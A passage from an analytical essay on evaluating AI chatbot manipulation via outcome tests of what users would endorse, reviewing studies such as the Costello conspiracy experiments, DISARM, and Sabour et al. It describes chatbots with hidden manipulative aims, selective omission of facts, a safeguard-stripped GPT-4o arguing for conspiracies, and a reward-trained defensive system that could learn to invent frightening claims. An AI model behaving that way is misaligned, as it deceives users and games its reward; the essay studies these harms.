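Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob either way. She works around his reasoning instead of engaging with it, and even if her judgment is better than his, that doesn't entitle her to make up his mind for him. His new belief is also fragile, because he won't know what to say when somebody else mentions the facts. An evaluator could detect this by questioning Bob again after he has come across those facts. But if his belief survived, the test couldn't account for his complaint that Anna had decided what he should hear.

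The same problem can arise on a much larger scale. Breakey discusses the philosopher Stephen John's argument that scientists should sometimes hide how science works. John says the public has an idealised picture of science, so people who learn that researchers routinely exclude some data may wrongly start to doubt global warming. An outcome test might well permit the secrecy, since many of these people would presumably believe in global warming again once they understood why researchers exclude data. Breakey objects that scientists would be treating people's beliefs as tools.

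A defender of the test can reply that every speaker leaves something out. Breakey himself allows a speaker who is short of time to concentrate on the points she finds most telling. Anna differs from that speaker in her reason for leaving the facts out, and Tarsney deliberately ignores such reasons. Tarsney also argues that bypassing someone's deliberation can be harmless, for instance if an adviser is so trustworthy that people simply do as he suggests. That seems right, but people who trust an adviser in this way usually assume he would tell them anything they would want to know.

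### Good reasons, badly used

In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that persuading someone with good reasons can wrong her. They count an influence as rational persuasion if the speaker changes the listener's mind only by giving her reasons, the listener changes her mind because she recognises those reasons, and the speaker intends both.

In one of their examples, Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has met today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open. She still fails the outcome test if the closure, which anyone walking past could see, counts as available information.

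The test does worse when only the speaker has the information. Suppose a fund company's chatbot has access to an internal memo saying that the managed fund's fee will double next month. Maya asks whether the fee is stable, and the chatbot replies, truthfully, that it hasn't changed in ten years. Tarsney's conditions include only public information, so even under them Maya wouldn't know about the increase, and the reply passes the test.

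To fix this, Maya's briefing should include any relevant information the system could access when it answered. An evaluator can identify that information from the system's files and instructions without deciding whether the system has beliefs. The honest adviser who recommended an embezzler's fund would still pass, because he had no access to the truth.

Another of Mitchell and Douglas's examples is harder to handle this way. Bertha has just discovered that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has excellent reasons for one option and presses them on her unasked. Bertha might end up with the choice she would endorse, but Alice has hurried her into a decision she had a right to think through by herself first. Even if Bertha had already decided, Alice's arguments might have caused her needless self-doubt. A chatbot could intrude in the same way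 on a woman who only wanted a clinic's opening hours.

The natural defence of the test is that Alice is intrusive rather than manipulative, which seems right. Mitchell and Douglas claim only that rational persuasion can be wrong, other things being equal, and a test for manipulation doesn't have to detect every way of treating someone badly.

*Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, a published reply to them, describes someone choosing between two diets, each supported by factual and scientific arguments. She can't judge which arguments are stronger, so her choice may depend on which side she hears first, and that choice could affect her health for years. If two reasonable briefings would lead her to different diets, a test that requires the briefings to agree gives no result. A chatbot could therefore determine her diet just by giving its reasons first.

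### When every reply passes

The influence that comes from speaking first to a person is much greater when one company speaks first to nearly everyone. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries that persuasive AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the arguments people draw on when they discuss moral, political and social questions.

Suppose there are forty good arguments about rent control, and almost everyone in a country asks the same chatbot about it. The chatbot gives each person the same six, three on each side. Everyone comes away better informed, and no reply is deceptive. But journalists and politicians use the chatbot too, so the other thirty-four arguments gradually drop out of public debate. The company that runs the chatbot has then decided, perhaps with good intentions, which arguments the country discusses.

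After a few years the chatbot may also have written much of the public record. Its replies could then score well simply because the same company supplied both the answers and the benchmark.

Tarsney is aware that scale matters. He points out that one party could gain a significant advantage in an election merely by getting access to a better system a few months before its rival. But his definitions apply to individual statements, so this advantage doesn't count as manipulation unless some of the party's statements mislead people.

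One could reasonably reply that the problem is power, which needs a different remedy, such as competition law. We can object to one man owning every newspaper without showing that he has manipulated any of his readers. McKenna's worry is therefore a poor objection to Tarsney's definition, but it is a good reason not to conclude that a company's influence is harmless just because its statements pass the test.

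### People who are glad they changed

Ruth has used the same chatbot for three years with its memory switched on. It knows that she likes gardening and detective novels, so it suggests garden visits and detective novels, which she enjoys. She no longer notices the poster for a local choir, which would once have caught her eye, and she is quite happy with her life.

Sylvie Delacroix describes a harm of this kind in *Below Belief* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience*, 2026). A chatbot that tailors its answers to a person's profile can weaken her ability to see something as important when her habits don't single it out. It can do this without changing any of her beliefs, and she may be content with, or even proud of, who she has become.

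If an evaluator asks Ruth today what she would endorse, he is asking someone the chatbot has already changed. He could instead consider what the Ruth of three years ago would have endorsed, given the relevant information and time to think. This helps in some cases. Suppose the chatbot had gradually persuaded her that her friends were a waste of time. She might now be glad to be rid of them, but her earlier self would have been appalled, so the chatbot would fail the test.

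The earlier benchmark can also condemn good influences. A music course might leave Ruth bored by songs she used to love, which her earlier self wouldn't have wanted, but the teacher hasn't manipulated her. We can't fix this by condemning an influence only when the earlier and later Ruth both object, because the Ruth who has dropped her friends wouldn't object to what the chatbot did. The difference seems to be how the changes came about. She signed up for a course that she knew might change her taste, whereas the chatbot influenced her friendships while she thought it was helping her plan her week.

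Asking the earlier Ruth doesn't change the result in the choir case, since she would have been happy with each garden visit too. But she might object to the arrangement as a whole. An evaluator could show her what three years of such suggestions would be like and ask whether she would switch the memory on. If she would, the arrangement passes the test, though Delacroix would still see a harm. A defender of the test can accept that there is a harm but deny that it is manipulation, especially as Delacroix holds that the harm doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. It would be hard to find out how often this harm occurs, because the measures used in persuasion trials wouldn't detect it.

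### Honest statements that people misread

The test can also be too harsh. Suppose a woman gets a positive result from a cancer screening and asks a chatbot what the result means. The chatbot correctly replies that 1% of the women screened have the cancer, that the screening detects 90% of those cancers, and that it wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. After reading this, she raises her estimate of the chance that she has cancer from 50% to 90%.

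Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have the cancer, and 9 of these test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 test positive. So only 9 of the about 98 women who test positive have the cancer, or about 9%.

One careless reader wouldn't make the reply deceptive, but it fails the test if most women in her position misread it as she did, even though it is accurate and nobody meant to mislead them. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. On a view like that, a reply that served no such goal would be a bad explanation rather than a deception.

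Still, the verdict is useful whatever we call it. A developer who discovers the misreading can have the chatbot say that 9 of every 98 women with a positive result have the cancer, without having to find anyone to blame.

The test is less helpful with a man who distrusts chatbots so much that he believes the opposite of whatever they tell him. If a chatbot truthfully tells him that a vaccine is safe, he becomes surer that it is dangerous, so the reply fails the test. If it told him the vaccine was dangerous, he would move towards the belief he would endorse under better conditions, so the lie would pass. Training a system only to do well on the test could therefore teach it to lie to people like him.

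### Does a strict norm have to match ordinary usage?

Tarsney could reply that his definition doesn't have to match what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. He wants a standard that lawmakers and engineers can use, and says we should be willing to count behaviour by AI as deceptive or manipulative even if we wouldn't describe the same behaviour that way in a person. He quotes Owain Evans and colleagues on why stricter norms may suit AI: systems might consistently meet higher standards than people can, their right to lie may seem less important than ours, and it could cost much less to monitor them.

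Even a theory of the ordinary concept of manipulation doesn't have to fit every intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a well-supported theory might lead us to revise our judgments about some tactics.

This is a good defence of the verdict on the cancer reply. A regulator can recall contaminated food even if nobody contaminated it on purpose, and a strict norm for AI can likewise catch a misleading reply that we would forgive in a person. But this defence works only where the test is stricter than ordinary morality, and the test is more lenient about Anna's omissions and the chatbot that kept quiet about the memo. Most of us would be angry with a friend who knew that a fee was about to double and told us only that it hadn't changed in ten years, yet the test would allow a chatbot to do this.

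### Adding a method test

One repair is to reject any statement that fails either an outcome test or a method test. A person's objection to a method works better as a warning sign than as the definition of a bad method, so the method test could consist of a few rules that she can waive in advance. Two rules would cover most of these cases. A system shouldn't say anything it has good evidence is false, and it shouldn't select facts according to which side they help.

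Some cases are hard to classify under the second rule. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, citing the selective use of facts as an example. But an evaluator can catch clear violations without knowing what a system intends. The evaluator could ask a chatbot to compare Maya's two funds 100 times with their real fees and 100 times with the fees swapped. If the chatbot mentioned fees in 90 replies when the managed fund was cheaper but only 12 when that fund was more expensive, a tendency to keep answers short would not explain the difference.

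| Case | Outcome test | Method rules |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a police investigation to keep Maya in the fund she would endorse | Passes on her choice, fails on her belief about the manager | Fails |
| Anna hides facts that Bob would have set aside after some thought | Passes | Fails |
| A chatbot keeps quiet about a fee increase that only its owner knows about | Passes, unless the briefing includes the memo | Fails if it would have mentioned a fee cut |
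| Alice presses good reasons on Bertha | Passes if Bertha would endorse the choice | Passes |
| A chatbot gives a whole country the same six arguments | Passes | Passes |
| Ruth becomes content with a narrower life | Passes if she would have accepted the arrangement | Passes |
| Most women misread accurate screening figures | Fails | Passes |

The rules fix the first three cases. They don't fix Bertha's case unless we add a rule against unrequested advice on personal decisions, which would be sensible for a chatbot but would cover more than manipulation. They also don't change Ruth's case or the rent-control debate.

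Adding a method test can't clear the cancer reply either, because the reply would still fail the original test. We could clear it by condemning only statements that fail both tests, but that would also clear Anna whenever Bob would have come to share her view anyway, so no single verdict handles both cases well.

David Godden, whose proposal Breakey discusses, suggests a condition that covers both outcome and method. Interfering with what someone learns can be justified, on his view, if it improves her reasoning enough that she can later understand and endorse the interference. This is stricter than asking whether she is glad about the result. Bob would have to learn what Anna hid and why, and be able to judge whether she was right to hide it. Breakey doubts that a single act of manipulation could achieve this, though years of carefully selected lessons might do it for a child. Godden's condition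 therefore suits schools better than it suits a chatbot that answers one question about savings.

For chatbots, it seems better to report the two results separately. If a reply fails only the outcome test, as the cancer reply does, the developer should rewrite it. If it fails the method test, the user has a complaint even if she likes the outcome, and the developer should find out why the system used that method.

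## Can experiments reveal what people would endorse?

An evaluator can find out whether a chatbot picks its facts to favour one side by reading enough of its replies. To find out whether a reply led Maya away from what she would endorse, he has to know three things about Maya. Take the question of whether the index fund will leave her with more money. He needs her credence without the chatbot's reply, her credence after reading it, and the credence she would have after seeing the relevant information and thinking it over. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because each is what would happen to the same person under one set of conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. If we write them as *B*₀, *B*₁ and *B*\*, and measure distance by subtraction, the reply misled Maya if

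|*B*₁ − *B*\*| > |*B*₀ − *B*\*|

Maya's earlier figures give 0.55 on the left and 0.40 on the right, so it did.

Nobody can observe all three without an earlier exposure altering a later measurement, a problem researchers call carry-over. The evaluator can ask Maya for her credence just before the reply, which can stand in for *B*₀, and again as soon as she has read it. But the benchmark also requires her to study the briefing. If she does that first, she reads the chatbot's reply as a well-informed saver, and it may no longer fool her. If she reads the reply first, she brings its effects to the briefing. She may have come to trust the experienced team, or have told her sister that she is moving her money and not want to back down.

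Tarsney proposes, in general terms, that an evaluator compare people's beliefs or choices at baseline, after they have seen a system's output, and in the best approximation to semi-ideal conditions the evaluator can arrange. The evaluator would repeat this for many people and many questions, perhaps with prompts that encourage the system to deceive. Tarsney doesn't say whether to measure the same people in all three conditions. Measuring the same people may let one condition affect their answers in the next, while measuring different people shows only how the groups differ.

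### What averages hide

Suppose a group of savers estimate the chance that they will sell their shares in the next crash. Half have records showing that they rarely sell, and the other half have sold in every crash so far. They all know themselves well. The first half put the chance at 0.2, the second half put it at 0.8, and spending a weekend reviewing their own brokerage statements wouldn't change either estimate. A chatbot then tells everyone that about half of all savers sell in a crash, and they all move to 0.5.

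The average credence was 0.5 before the message, is 0.5 after it, and would be 0.5 after the briefing. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that the message had no effect, although everyone is now 0.3 further from their benchmark.

He can detect this by recording where people start. Among savers who start at 0.2, those who get the message end at 0.5 and those who get the briefing stay at 0.2, so he can see the harm by comparing people with the same starting point. He could also match people by age, experience or past trades.

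But people who look alike can still have different benchmarks. Suppose 200 savers all start at 0.5 and match on everything the evaluator has recorded. He gives 100 of them the briefing and the other 100 a chatbot's reply. In each group, 50 end at 0.3 and 50 at 0.7. The reply may have taken everyone exactly to their benchmark. Or it may have taken those whose benchmark was 0.7 down to 0.3 and those whose benchmark was 0.3 up to 0.7, leaving everyone 0.4 from their benchmark when they had started 0.2 away. The data would look the same in both cases, and recruiting another 10,000 savers wouldn't help, because no one receives both the reply and the briefing.

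A reasonable compromise is to give one group the reply and then the briefing, and another group only the briefing. In the first group, the evaluator has three credences for each person and can count how many people the reply moved the wrong way. The second group is a check on carry-over. If its members end at 0.70 on average, and those who read the reply first end at 0.62, the reply has moved the benchmark 0.08 towards the position it argued for. Equal averages would be evidence against carry-over but not conclusive, since carry-over could raise some people's benchmarks and lower others'.

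Carry-over of this size matters only in close cases. The chatbot's reply moved Maya from 0.30 to 0.15, so by subtraction it would pass only if she were below 0.225 after the briefing. If her true benchmark is 0.70, carry-over would have to lower her post-briefing figure by more than 0.475 for the reply to pass wrongly.

### The price of one answer

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points, on a belief scale from 0 to 100, between people who read a message and people who don't. The number of people he needs in each group is roughly

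*n* = 2 × *σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how widely they vary, and *δ* is the difference he wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives him an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With a standard deviation of 25 points, *n* is 2 × 625 × 7.85 / 9, or about 1,090.

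Asking people for their beliefs beforehand can reduce the number of people needed, because much of the variation in their final answers was there at the start. If the two answers have a correlation of *ρ*, an analysis that adjusts for the earlier answer needs only 1 − *ρ*² times as many people. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number from 1,090 to about 390.

That correlation may be too high for people who have just spent hours reconsidering the question. If it were 0.5, the evaluator would need about 820 people per group. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) measured people's beliefs before and after they talked to a manipulative chatbot, and the changes had a standard deviation of 25 points. If the changes varied that much here, simply subtracting each person's starting belief would leave the evaluator needing 1,090 people per group again.

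The benchmark is the expensive part. If 1,090 people each study and think for six hours, judging one message takes 6,540 hours of deliberation. At the $14 an hour that Smith and colleagues paid their participants, this would cost about $92,000, excluding the briefing. With 390 people, it would cost about $33,000. Either sample gives the evaluator only an average. If first-time investors make up 30% of recruits, detecting a 3-point effect among them as well would require about 3,600 people in each group.

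The same briefing group can serve as the benchmark for a hundred different replies about the same two funds, as long as the replies go to similar savers, so each reply doesn't need its own group. This would suit a company that sends out a few standard messages. It would help less with a chatbot that answers questions on many subjects, such as funds, diets and divorce.

Tarsney admits that such an evaluation is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply retrain a model into a new variant for each marketing or political campaign. He therefore wants AI systems to do part of the evaluation, which raises the question of whether they can predict what people would endorse. Researchers have run less demanding experiments that test parts of the comparison.

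### Correcting people afterwards

In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people received something close to a misleading message followed by a briefing. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. With some of them, it argued for a conspiracy theory, and their belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. These participants then read that the AI might have used false or made-up information, and talked to a second copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

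One participant in a later experiment was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the misleading conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. If we take 10% as the benchmark, the AI left this person 89 percentage points too confident.

People's opinions of the AI would not have revealed any of this. They rated how much they had heard that was new to them on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the AI 6.2 when it argued for the theory and 5.1 when it argued against. They also thought its arguments for the theory were stronger, and judged it about equally unbiased in both roles. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because participants had picked theories they found half plausible, so they found the AI more pleasant when it agreed with them.

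The rating after the correction still falls short of a semi-ideal judgment. People gave it minutes after a second AI had argued with them and just after learning that the first had probably lied to them, without balanced evidence or much time to think. A fall to below the starting point could mean that they had learned something, that they were annoyed and overreacted, or that the second AI was as persuasive as the first.

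Some of the misleading conversation's effect may also have survived the correction. People ended 12.1 points below their starting belief when the AI only argued against the theory, compared with about 6 points when it misled them and then corrected them. When Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. The comparison is imperfect, because one AI was arguing against the whole theory and the other only had to rebut particular falsehoods.

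Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, arguments for the theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Much of what misled people there was presumably true, so rebutting only the false claims wouldn't give them the context they were missing. This kind of correction wouldn't have applied to Maya's case either, because her chatbot said nothing false.

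A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, suggests a different way to study endorsement. Participants wrote a mock social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Three of the models usually complied when told to argue for the theory, and they raised belief about as much as arguments against it lowered belief. But with these models, the proportion who would publicly support the theory rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance.

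One could read this as evidence that people did not fully endorse their new beliefs. If so, willingness to post would be a convenient measure of endorsement, since asking "would you put your name to this?" takes ten seconds. The researchers' explanation is that people are more careful about posting things that may be false, because being wrong in public damages their reputation. That fits too, and it makes willingness to post a doubtful guide to endorsement in private matters. Maya might be sure of her choice of fund and still have no wish to post about it.

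### When the researchers decide what is best

Researchers can score people's choices much more easily if they settle in advance which option is best. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, where 233 people talked to an AI agent about imaginary decisions involving money or personal conflicts. Each decision had four options, one that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. One group talked to a neutral agent that tried to help them. A second group's agent had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third group's agent had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics.

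In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the plain manipulative agent, 60% with the manipulative agent that had the tactics, and 28% with the neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62% for the plain manipulative agent and 36% for the neutral one.) In personal decisions, they switched in 42%, 42% and 13% of cases, respectively. Most people found each agent helpful, including 87% of those who discussed money with the plain manipulative agent. Asking users whether a chatbot helped them would therefore have missed most of the problem here too.

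Sabour and colleagues compared their manipulative agents with a neutral one, so they could separate manipulation from ordinary bad decisions. But their standard of a good choice is the objective kind that Tarsney wanted to avoid. In the personal scenarios, the best option was always to tackle the problem actively, and the harmful options were withdrawing from it, venting or blaming oneself. Someone who has spent ten years trying to resolve a conflict with her brother might well endorse withdrawing from it for a while.

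This objection is weaker for some of the money scenarios, where one of the harmful options was a product that didn't exist. Hardly anyone would buy that after a weekend's research, so the participants would probably share the researchers' verdict. The results are therefore good evidence about scams but weaker evidence about matters of judgment. Sabour and colleagues explained the best option to everyone at the end. Letting participants then choose again, and argue with the explanation if they disagreed, would bring the design closer to testing what people would endorse, with little extra work.

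### Warning people during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tested what happens when people learn, during a conversation, how an AI is trying to influence them. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging the user towards risky financial decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted the chat after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click to see the tactic highlighted and the hidden motive named.

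Participants who did not get the warnings shifted their beliefs 15.3 points towards the position the chatbot promoted, compared with 3.3 points for those who did. Warned participants also thought the advice was more biased and were less inclined to follow it.

Nobody in either group saw balanced information about the topic, so we can't treat the 3.3 points as what people would have accepted if they had understood what was going on, and the other 12 as manipulation. Someone who learns that her adviser is manipulating her may reject his good arguments along with his bad ones. It might have been right for her to keep her view, or to move the other way. People's confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, which suggests that feeling surer has little to do with being better informed.

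The study includes something close to a method test. At the end, all participants learned the chatbot's hidden aim and rated its advice again. Ratings dropped in both groups, and on three of the five questions they dropped further among people who had not seen the warnings. This is fairly direct evidence that participants objected to how the chatbot had advised them.

The labels were also better than any real system could currently provide, because Smith and colleagues took them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labeled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, at 0.01 to 0.11. A warning system that had to infer tactics from the text would sometimes flag honest replies and miss manipulative ones,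 and nobody knows how much of the 12-point difference would remain with those errors.

Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them doesn't weaken every kind of persuasion. Costello and Pennycook (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report that conversations with an AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when people knew its aim. The effect also persisted when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or halved the length of its replies. It shrank substantially only when the AI could not use facts and evidence.

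The two studies suggest that disclosure undermines persuasion by flattery or false urgency but not persuasion by evidence. If so, an evaluator could reveal a message's methods to some of its readers and see whether it still persuaded them. But the results may differ because the disclosures did. Costello and Pennycook's participants learned the AI's goal, while Smith and colleagues' participants saw the word "manipulative" and a label on one reply after another. To separate the two explanations, a further study should put the same labels on honest, balanced advice. If people discount that advice just as heavily, the labels themselves reduce persuasion, regardless of the quality of the advice.

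### A weekend of deliberation

Political scientists have put people in something like semi-ideal conditions for decades, though not to study manipulation. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, studies and discusses the issues, and then answers the questionnaire again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

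*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment called America in One Room. In September 2019, it brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants talked in groups of about 13, put questions to panels of experts, and gave their final answers in confidence, so they were under no pressure to agree. Another 844 people answered the same questionnaires without attending.

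Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals, and ended up significantly closer on 20 of them. Republican opinion on the harshest immigration proposals shifted by up to 40 percentage points. The opinions of people who stayed at home hardly changed.

This poll is nearer to Tarsney's benchmark than any of the AI experiments, because people saw both sides and had time to think, though not much. If each of the five subjects had one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, people had about 20 minutes per proposal. They also talked to other people, which isn't part of Tarsney's definition. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier polls tested information separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

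That finding is a problem for using a written briefing as the benchmark. If reading alone barely changes people's views, almost any message that does change them will seem to lead people away from what they would endorse, though the same message may seem acceptable if the benchmark includes discussion. Both procedures satisfy Tarsney's two conditions, so an evaluator would have to defend the choice between them or require both to give the same result. The problem is probably smaller for Maya, since she can learn something definite from a fee schedule, whereas someone can read a great deal about immigration without knowing what to conclude.

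In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up with the same people ten months later. They had combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before the weekend | At the end of it | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
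| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The bottom row is a real case in which opposite shifts partly cancelled out in the average. The overall score moved by only 0.27 because people moved left on immigration and foreign policy but right on the economy. Conservatives' overall scores also tended to move left and liberals' to move right, which further reduced the average change.

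By the following summer, about 70% of the change in opinion on immigration and 85% of the change on the economy had disappeared. So if a chatbot had shifted one of these voters on immigration, an evaluator's judgment of the chatbot could depend on whether the evaluator used her view from the Sunday afternoon or from July.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal does not matter for consulting the public, because the purpose is to learn what people think when they have just weighed the arguments. Afterwards they forget things and go back to their usual friends and news. For an endorsement test, this seems right about forgetting too. If Maya can no longer remember the fees in July, her opinion then isn't a better guide to what she would accept when informed. But some voters may have changed their minds again for good reasons, perhaps because of something that happened since. An evaluator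 could tell the difference by reviewing the main points of the briefing with them and asking again. People who had merely forgotten should return to their Sunday answers.

A year after the weekend, participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attributed this to participants having become more engaged in politics. An evaluator who looked only at policy opinions would have thought the weekend's effect had worn off.

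### Approval and regret in real conversations

All these people knew that they were taking part in a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, without any researcher reading them. They were looking for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act against her values. They call this disempowerment potential, and the parts about values are close to what a hypothetical-endorsement test is meant to detect.

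Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might badly distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. In a typical pattern, the chatbot confirmed a user's suspicion that people were spying on him, and he then came back with a bigger suspicion.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got more approval than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, for instance when they sent a partner a message the chatbot had written and then complained that "it wasn't me".

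Approval is therefore a bad proxy for endorsement, at least for beliefs. If a chatbot convinces someone that his neighbours are stalking him, he is grateful for the help. The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a product of the method, so they are less encouraging than they look. The researchers used regret as one sign that a user had acted against his values, and people who regret what a chatbot made them do are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

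Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it. Most people who send a disastrous message probably don't go back to tell the chatbot. Most of the users who had taken on false beliefs expressed no regret and seemed to go on believing. The researchers therefore treat their counts of actual harm, 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions, as probable minimums. They also couldn't know what the same users would have believed or done after a different answer, so the figures don't show how much the chatbot changed either.

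A survey a few months later would find more regret, but the answers would also depend on luck. Maya will probably regret choosing the managed fund if it has a terrible year, even after a full and fair comparison, and she won't regret it if the fund has a wonderful year, even if the chatbot hid the fees. It would be better to show her what the reply left out and ask what she would have done if she had known it that evening. Hindsight would still affect her answer, so the evaluator should ask before she has seen how the fund performed.

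## Can an AI system predict what a person would endorse?

To avoid running a human trial for every reply, Tarsney proposes defensive systems, AI systems that detect or counteract misleading statements by other AI systems. They would assess individual statements and add context. They would also look for patterns across many statements to warn people about a model or political campaign that regularly misleads them.

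### Training on the results of inquiry

Tarsney suggests reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better outputs so that it produces more like them. The system would earn rewards for notes whose effect on readers matches what people conclude after sustained inquiry. He doesn't work out the details, but with Maya's two funds the training might go like this:

1. Researchers give a group of savers a briefing and two weeks to think, then record their credences that the index fund will leave them with more money. Suppose the average is 0.70.
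2. The defensive system reads the chatbot's reply about the award and the experienced team, and writes several notes that could appear beneath it.
3. Similar savers each read the reply with one of the notes. Suppose their average credence is 0.30 with a note about who gives out the award, and 0.62 with a note that lists both funds' fees.
4. The researchers reward the system for the note about fees, because it leaves readers closer to 0.70.
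5. After many rounds on many subjects, they test the system on subjects it has never seen.

If the system does well in the last step, it can write notes for millions of replies without anyone repeating the first step for each one. Tarsney thinks developers might then be able to afford the process, since they would need the human data only once per generation of AI systems.

The reward has the same loophole as an outcome test that looks only at choices. A note that invented a police investigation into the managed fund might also bring readers to 0.70, and rewarding it would train the system to frighten people. Tarsney says a defensive system must be factually accurate, and he expects models to make up fewer facts as they become more capable. But a more capable system might also learn that a well-chosen false claim earns a reward. Researchers should throw out false and one-sided notes before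 measuring readers' reactions. Tarsney's simpler alternative is to have human evaluators investigate each statement themselves and then rate how helpful the notes are.

### Which model, what prompt, what original output

Some laws already require a label on AI-generated content. Tarsney would add to that label the exact model version, the prompt (the instructions the model received) and the model's full, unedited output.

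A defensive system that could identify the model's version could collect evidence from many replies. If one version had left out fees in hundreds of conversations, the system could warn Maya before she read the next reply. It could also check the prompt to see whether somebody had told the model to mislead her, for instance by promoting the managed fund and avoiding mention of costs. Comparing the unedited output with the published text would expose a campaign that asked a trustworthy model for a balanced answer and published half of it.

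A few sentences are probably too short to carry a hidden copy of a long prompt, so Tarsney thinks it more promising to keep logs of what models write. He imagines a code on each piece of content that leads to these logs. Logging works if people can use a model only through the company that owns it, but not if a propagandist can download the model and run it on his own computer.

Disclosure can also conflict with privacy. If a fund company's prompt contained Maya's age, savings and record of panic selling, publishing it would reveal these details to anyone who scanned the code. One solution is to give the defensive system the whole prompt but publish a version without personal details.

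### Guessing slow judgments from fast ones

A defensive system that judges a reply, rather than just adding a note to it, has to predict what the reader would think after proper inquiry. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried an early version of this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They hoped a model could learn from many quick judgments and a few slow ones, because quick judgments are easier to collect and often agree with slow ones.

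More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments across two tasks. In one, they judged claims about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during a further 60 seconds and then a further 180. In the other, they judged whether political claims were true. They could search the web, and had periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

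The researchers scored predictions of the slow judgments by their average squared error. Always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.137 on the political claims and 0.138 on the estimates. A system meant to save people's time would have few slow judgments to learn from, so the researchers hid 97% of them from the algorithms. The lowest errors were then 0.127 and 0.112. One of the two best methods relied on other people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's content and who was answering. It would therefore have no basis for predicting a person's judgment of a reply that nobody had studied yet.

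Evans and colleagues also scored an imaginary predictor that always predicted everyone would be certain of the truth. Its error on the political claims was 0.242, much worse than guessing 50%, so a system can have the right answer to every question and still be bad at predicting what people will conclude.

The researchers blamed their data, in which the slow judgments differed too little from the fast ones, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and real differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Ought, a research organisation that took part, lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. *Agree or Disagree*, another early attempt, had more data, with over 100,000 judgments, but its best predictions of individuals' opinions only slightly beat guessing the majority view.

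Today's language models interpret the questions far better than those algorithms did, but we still lack records of what people conclude after long thought. Judgments made after six minutes are a poor substitute for those made after a weekend of thought, as in Maya's case.

### Rating advice after its consequences

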